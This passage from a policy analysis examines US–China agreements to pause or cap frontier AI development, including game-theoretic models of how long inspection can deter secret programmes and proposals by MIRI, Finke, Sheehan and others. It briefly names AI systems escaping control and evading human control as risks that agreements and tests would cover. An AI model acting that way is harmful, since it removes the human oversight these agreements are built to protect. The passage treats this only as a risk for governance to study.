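In his model, both countries stop improving their systems but keep building data centres, and each country's number of chips doubles every six months, reaching 16 times the original number after two years. He assumes that quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme launched then would start out four times as fast as one launched on the first day. A secret programme would take 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader if launched at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if launched after a year and 5.7 if launched after two. An observer who compared only the two countries' published systems would see no change.

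He then asks whether inspection could still deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly and succeeds gets 3.2, while the country that waited gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both race.

Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, in findings per month, and *w* the number of months in which a discovery still comes in time. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

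*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

Inspection also costs money. Each country pays 27*m*, and it would rather race than pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. So *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if

*w* ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for inspection |
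|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the window is shorter than 6.89 months. From then on, inspection strict enough to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth, and both countries would rather race. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. With a two-month delay in restarting development after a discovery, the agreement could last only 10.9 months.

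Deterrence is a weak standard here, because at the start of the pause the least inspection that deters cheating would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. It still deters because a country would lose more by being caught than it would gain by cheating successfully. A government that wanted to keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10% would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would accept. Both countries may also race even when cooperation is possible, because racing remains an equilibrium of the game.

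The date also depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and he says no evidence guides the most important ones. With the catastrophe risks from his own simulation, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. If the simulation starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, cooperation lasts about three days. The shrinking window is a sounder result than any specific date because it follows from the growth in computing power.

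The agreement would be shorter still with China as the follower. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which it could achieve with less than 2% of the leader's computing power. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 gives China about 6% of the leader's computing power, which by Gan's assumptions would produce a quarter of the leader's speed. In his closest case, 27%, the lead is still six months, but at the start the follower needs only nine months to catch up, and the agreement can last until month 8.0. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, no agreement could start at the basic cost of inspection. Export controls on chips therefore make a pause easier to police, although they also make China less willing to join one.

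Gan's model can also be used to measure the Chinese complaint about being kept in second place. Suppose both countries face the same risk of catastrophe and value survival equally, but the leader would have 60% of the control in a race and keeps that share under an agreement. Both countries then gain from cooperating, the leader by 1.62 and the follower by 1.38. But the follower is more tempted to cheat, and the last date when cooperation is possible moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9.

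The calculation challenges Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities.

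A five-year pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Committing both countries to equal and verified safety research makes cooperation more valuable, but extends the agreement only to month 25.5. This does not prove that Plan A would fail. Gan's example pauses development earlier, when AI can automate the engineering work behind new models but not yet outperform top scientists, so his dates do not transfer directly. Inspections might also be much cheaper or faster than he assumes if inspectors had already counted every chip. He also takes growth in computing power as given, but two governments able to count chips could agree to stop adding them, and in his model the window would then stop shrinking.

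### When matching raises restraint and when it lowers it

The payoff model from the fisheries and climate cases left out losing ground to a rival, which for AI may be the main drawback of holding back alone. Suppose each state also loses 2 for every unit by which its restraint exceeds its rival's, and gains 2 for every unit by which it falls short. A state acting alone then chooses two units less restraint than before, or none if it would have chosen less than two. Under matching, both states restrain themselves equally, so neither suffers this extra loss.

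Suppose too that the United States is the keener state, which is far from established. In the table, its stake is always 3.

| China's stake | Does restraint alone cost ground? | Each state alone | United States matches China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Yes | 1 and 0.5 (total 1.5) | 5 each (total 10) |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1 and 0 (total 1) | 1 each (total 2) |
| 0.5 | No | 3 and 0.5 (total 3.5) | 1 each (total 2) |

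When both countries care about the danger and fear falling behind, matching raises the American payoff from 3 to 17.5 and the Chinese payoff from about 4.6 to 12.5. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter describes this situation, and its signatories are right that neither country would do much alone.

If China cares much less, matching adds a little restraint as long as the United States would have done almost nothing by itself. But matching lowers China's payoff from 2.5 to 0.5. China would prefer that the United States slow down alone, and it slows down too only because the American pledge rules that out.

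But if the United States could slow down without losing its position, the pledge again lowers US restraint from 3 to 1. According to ChinaTalk, the United States could do this for moderate restraint, and in Gan's example the leader stays ahead for the first 12 months of a pause. After that, the leader fears falling behind and matching becomes useful. The same pledge can therefore hold back restraint that is possible now without losing the lead, while enabling a longer slowdown that would otherwise be too risky.

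The difference is largest if China refuses altogether. An American government that kept strictly to "we slow down if China does" would not slow down at all, even for the months when its lead would have protected it. A government that did not want to slow down could therefore make the promise and let Beijing take the blame.

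## Agreement designs proposed for frontier AI

A state that wants more restraint than its rival can try to change the conditions that make Underdal's law apply. It can attach a threat or a payment to the limit, so that the rival no longer judges the limit on its merits alone. It can also change what happens if the talks fail, or take steps that need nobody else's consent. Between November 2025 and October 2026, researchers proposed versions of each approach for frontier AI.

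### Pressing China to sign

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling, most obviously of China's supply of advanced chips, to get a mutual deal. China could avoid the throttling by accepting a deal, whereas Amodei wants chip controls whatever China does.

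The threat removes the condition that governments judge a limit only on its merits. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans did the same, but its members made up most of the market, and a country outside could do little to hurt them. China can hurt the United States a good deal, because it controls exports of the rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones. In 2025 it guaranteed supplies in return for lower tariffs, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings says that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components.

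The threat of chip restrictions may be losing force too. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. Washington could still threaten sanctions on Chinese companies for systematically distilling American models, which it had not imposed by September 2026, according to NDTV. In November it tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it can no longer use that step as a threat, but it could offer to lift those rules as part of a deal.

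Salib's claim about second place is plausible, since Chinese commentators have made a similar complaint. How much it matters depends on how far behind Beijing thinks it is. Qi cites a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models, from the 2026 Stanford AI Index. If Beijing believes this figure, it might accept a freeze because the two countries are nearly equal, or it might want to continue development because it is about to catch up.

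Pressure also conflicts with the claim about second place, because if Beijing refuses second place for fear of being at Washington's mercy, a threat to throttle its AI industry would confirm that fear. The proposal also assumes that the United States wants the deal more than China does, which is not established by the record of the talks.

### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt, possibly for decades, to progress towards AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. They think that developers are not on track to control such a system and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be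 unacceptable.

The proposed limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would each need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ceiling is well below the frontier. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

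To enforce this, governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, and move them into monitored facilities. They would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability level fall by a factor of three each year. Without the research ban, a training run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now could match one that takes 81 times as many today.

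An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus and could amend its text without the other members' consent. Underdal's law depends on unanimity, which the design removes for those other members. The law would still apply to the United States and China, since each keeps a veto over every new limit.

Neither state could weaken the agreed thresholds alone, which would normally protect the state that wants more restraint. But if researchers keep finding more efficient methods despite the ban, a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. If methods improved at the pre-ban rate, the Council would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds annually to hold capability steady. A state that wanted less restraint could refuse to update it.

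Scher and colleagues would let the head of the agreement's technical body tighten a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so either power could end it by withholding approval. If an emergency change instead stayed in force until both powers voted to cancel it, the more cautious power could keep it in place, but the less cautious one would have more reason to refuse to sign the agreement or to insist on a weak technical body.

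Each power could also block a "challenge inspection" of its own suspected sites, because these inspections need the Council's consensus. The draft borrows them from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. The United States and China could still use their own satellites and spies, and the draft forbids each to interfere with the other's.

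The draft is much harder on states outside the agreement. Members would deny them AI chips and the machines that make them, and could escalate to sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US and China halted without wider enforcement, the next country would probably catch up in only a couple of years.

The Montreal precedent fits this use of trade pressure better than it fits Salib's. The United States and China together would have leverage over almost every other country, and a few companies, above all Taiwan's TSMC, make most of the advanced chips. The draft would have Taiwan follow the rules without joining, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is a less reassuring precedent for the halt as a whole. By the draft's reasoning, the halt can't have any failures, but India, Pakistan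 and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty and North Korea left it.

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead and that neither government is worried enough yet to sign. China would also have reason to object to a halt, because American companies would keep their better existing models. The researchers suggest starting with transparency measures and adding commitments in stages. The early stages would ask little of either country, but the later ones would still need the consent that is missing today.

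### Who decides when a halt ends

Governments are more likely to sign a halt if they know how it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none defines what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

| Agreement | How long it lasts | Notice for leaving | Who left |
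|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan, whose notice ended the treaty for all |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States, in 2002 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year | United States, twice |
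| Finke's proposal | Five years, then a possible two more | Four months | |

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement capping the computing power used in training. He recommends that the cap run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for safely raising it. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. The signatories would then have to agree on the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

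Under these terms, each state acts alone again after five years unless they extend the agreement. The signatory that wants the least restraint therefore regains its veto on a fixed date, as the United States did when New START expired. That signatory could reject the conditions as too strict and then decline to extend. Companies would also have had five years to prepare for the end, which Finke himself sees as a danger of fixed time limits.

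Under the MIRI draft, the halt would instead continue until the Council agreed to relax it. This would favour the more cautious power, provided that leaving the agreement is difficult, and would make the other power less likely to sign.

Finke requires the signatories' approval because he expects them to disagree about the danger, and an independent body could set conditions that were too lax or too strict. If unanimity looked unlikely, he would let a designated subset of signatories decide, which would stop a small NATO member from holding up the rest. The United States and China would each keep a veto unless the subset excluded it, and neither would be likely to sign on those terms.

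Finke bases his four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would need to be free to respond within that time. If no outsider could catch up, he would drop the right to withdraw altogether. The shrinking inspection window that Gan calculated would also be a problem for a five-year cap, although Gan modelled a full pause, whereas Finke's cap would let systems keep improving through better methods.

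### Unequal caps and automatic updates

Both Finke and Scher and colleagues apply the same cap to the United States and China. No detailed proposal for different caps seems to have been published, although unequal terms would address the complaint about second place most directly.

The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of how unequal the caps would need to be. If each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, a lead of six and a half months is worth two doublings, so China would need a cap about four times the American one to draw level. The concession would be smaller than it appears, because Chinese companies have only about a sixteenth of the computing power and might struggle to use the higher cap. American critics would probably still attack it, and unequal caps, like the naval ratios, would need a date for revision.

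The two countries could also trade concessions across issues, with Washington accepting a legal duty to test in return for Chinese limits on publishing model weights. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) reports a suggestion to split the military uses of AI into separate treaties, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them. It cites the Paris Agreement, which negotiators weakened for every country so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Separate treaties would stop one dispute from blocking everything, but each would be limited to what its least willing party accepts, with no other issue to trade against.

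An opt-out procedure could help update the thresholds. Two states cannot form a majority, but an expert body could instead propose changes that bind both unless one objects in time. The MIRI draft comes closest to this, but its emergency changes lapse without approval. Neither Scher and colleagues nor Finke proposes such a procedure.

In the model with stakes of 3 and 2.5, matching pledges settle at 5 each, while 5.5 is best for the pair. If an expert body proposed 5.5, accepting it would lower the laggard's payoff of 12.5 by only about 0.1. The embarrassment of objecting in public might outweigh that loss. The body could achieve much less if the stakes were 3 and 1, because the laggard would not have signed an agreement for the body to update.

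The shipping and ozone agreements are encouraging precedents for quick technical updates, but their member governments had already accepted the main rule and were mostly adjusting numbers and dates. For frontier AI, the threshold would itself be the main rule. The United States fought the shipping framework even though it could have opted out, so either power might fight over membership of the expert body.

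### Steps that need no agreement

Some proposals avoid the veto by asking for no joint commitment. Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems for its own security, and the two would exchange information on new threats and on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and thinks that ones with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now.

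This exchange is close to pledge-and-review without the pledges, so each country would do only what it judged worthwhile alone. But the exchange could change that judgement. Chinese officials might learn that a danger is nearer than they thought, much as research on acid rain changed the positions of governments that had doubted the problem.

Shared methods could also make safety less burdensome. If the burden of any given amount of restraint halved, the two states in the model with stakes of 3 and 2.5 would choose 6 and 5 without any deal. Their total of 11 is slightly more than the 10 that matching produces at the original burden, when each state chooses 5. This could apply to testing, where a better method saves work, but not to a pause, whose main burden is lost time against a rival.

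Sheehan accepts that some of the methods would also make models more capable. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. He also says officials can judge in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, without trusting its promises. That is a fair point, though a government that understands a risk may still not act on it.

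Sheehan also rejects bargaining over chip controls. If China offered to do more on safety only in exchange for chips, he would walk away, because half-hearted safety work would not solve a complex problem. Developing countries phased out CFCs partly because others paid for it, but outsiders could measure CFC use. Careful testing is much harder to observe, and so harder to bargain for. Sheehan's objection is weaker for a cap on chips or training runs, which is more like the CFC case.

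In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States unilaterally commit not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it gained the ability to do so. They use "restraint" to mean this commitment, not slower development. The commitment is meant to make a rival less likely to attack out of fear of what American AI might become.

The commitment is hard to make believable. A government that planned to break the promise would also make it, and the gains from dominance could far outweigh the damage to its reputation. A later president might have different aims, or develop them once dominance was within reach. Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make misuse harder as well as more damaging to the government responsible, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how a model behaves.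 They think it is very hard to fully reassure a rival that is certain America will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it, but that uncertain rivals need less reassurance.

Reassurance might make second place more tolerable to China. In the version of the model where a state loses 2 for each unit it holds back beyond its rival, China has a stake of 2.5 and restrains itself by 0.5 when acting alone. If American promises halved that loss, it would choose 1.5 alone. Under a matching pledge it would still choose 5, because neither side would fall behind. Reassurance could also work against a deal. If Beijing wants a joint slowdown mainly because it fears American superintelligence, a convincing promise would remove that reason.

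The United States could also slow down alone for as long as its lead allowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies would lose revenue, but not necessarily to their Chinese competitors.

### Open exit and secret breach

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any binding agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, favours talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms. It warns that a signed deal rewards whoever does not honour it, since only those who do are restrained.

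R Street's example of open exit is Japan's departure from the Washington Naval Treaty. In its account, years of planning around the limits had left the other powers with navies suited to a treaty their rival no longer recognised. But Japan had to give two years' notice, and the treaty then ended for everyone. The United States, Britain and France accepted new limits on battleships in 1936, with a clause that let them build bigger ships if countries outside the agreement did. Japan also lost the naval race that followed.

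An AI agreement could copy those protections by releasing both sides as soon as one gave notice. The notice period would matter more than it did for battleships, because a state could prepare quietly and then finish during a short notice period. Four months may be too short if the other side has to rebuild research teams that broke up during a halt.

R Street cites the Soviet Union as an example of secret breach, since it built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. That convention had no inspections, so the example shows the danger of unverified promises more than of treaties in general. R Street anticipates this objection, arguing that AI has nothing like naval tonnage to count because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do.

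Scher and colleagues would count chips and operations instead. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about ones with 1,000. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach it in about 12 days and 10²⁵ in four months, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, which has a separate tier in the Chinese standards committee's framework. Counting chips might miss small violations, but it would make a secret frontier project slow or easy to spot.

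Research is harder to police, and R Street's argument is stronger here. It says that a compliant research programme looks the same as one that breaks the rules. Scher and colleagues would have the two governments interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this conceivable. The Soviet case suggests that whistleblowers help but may come late. Western governments learned the size of the biological weapons programme only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 17 years after Moscow had signed the ban.
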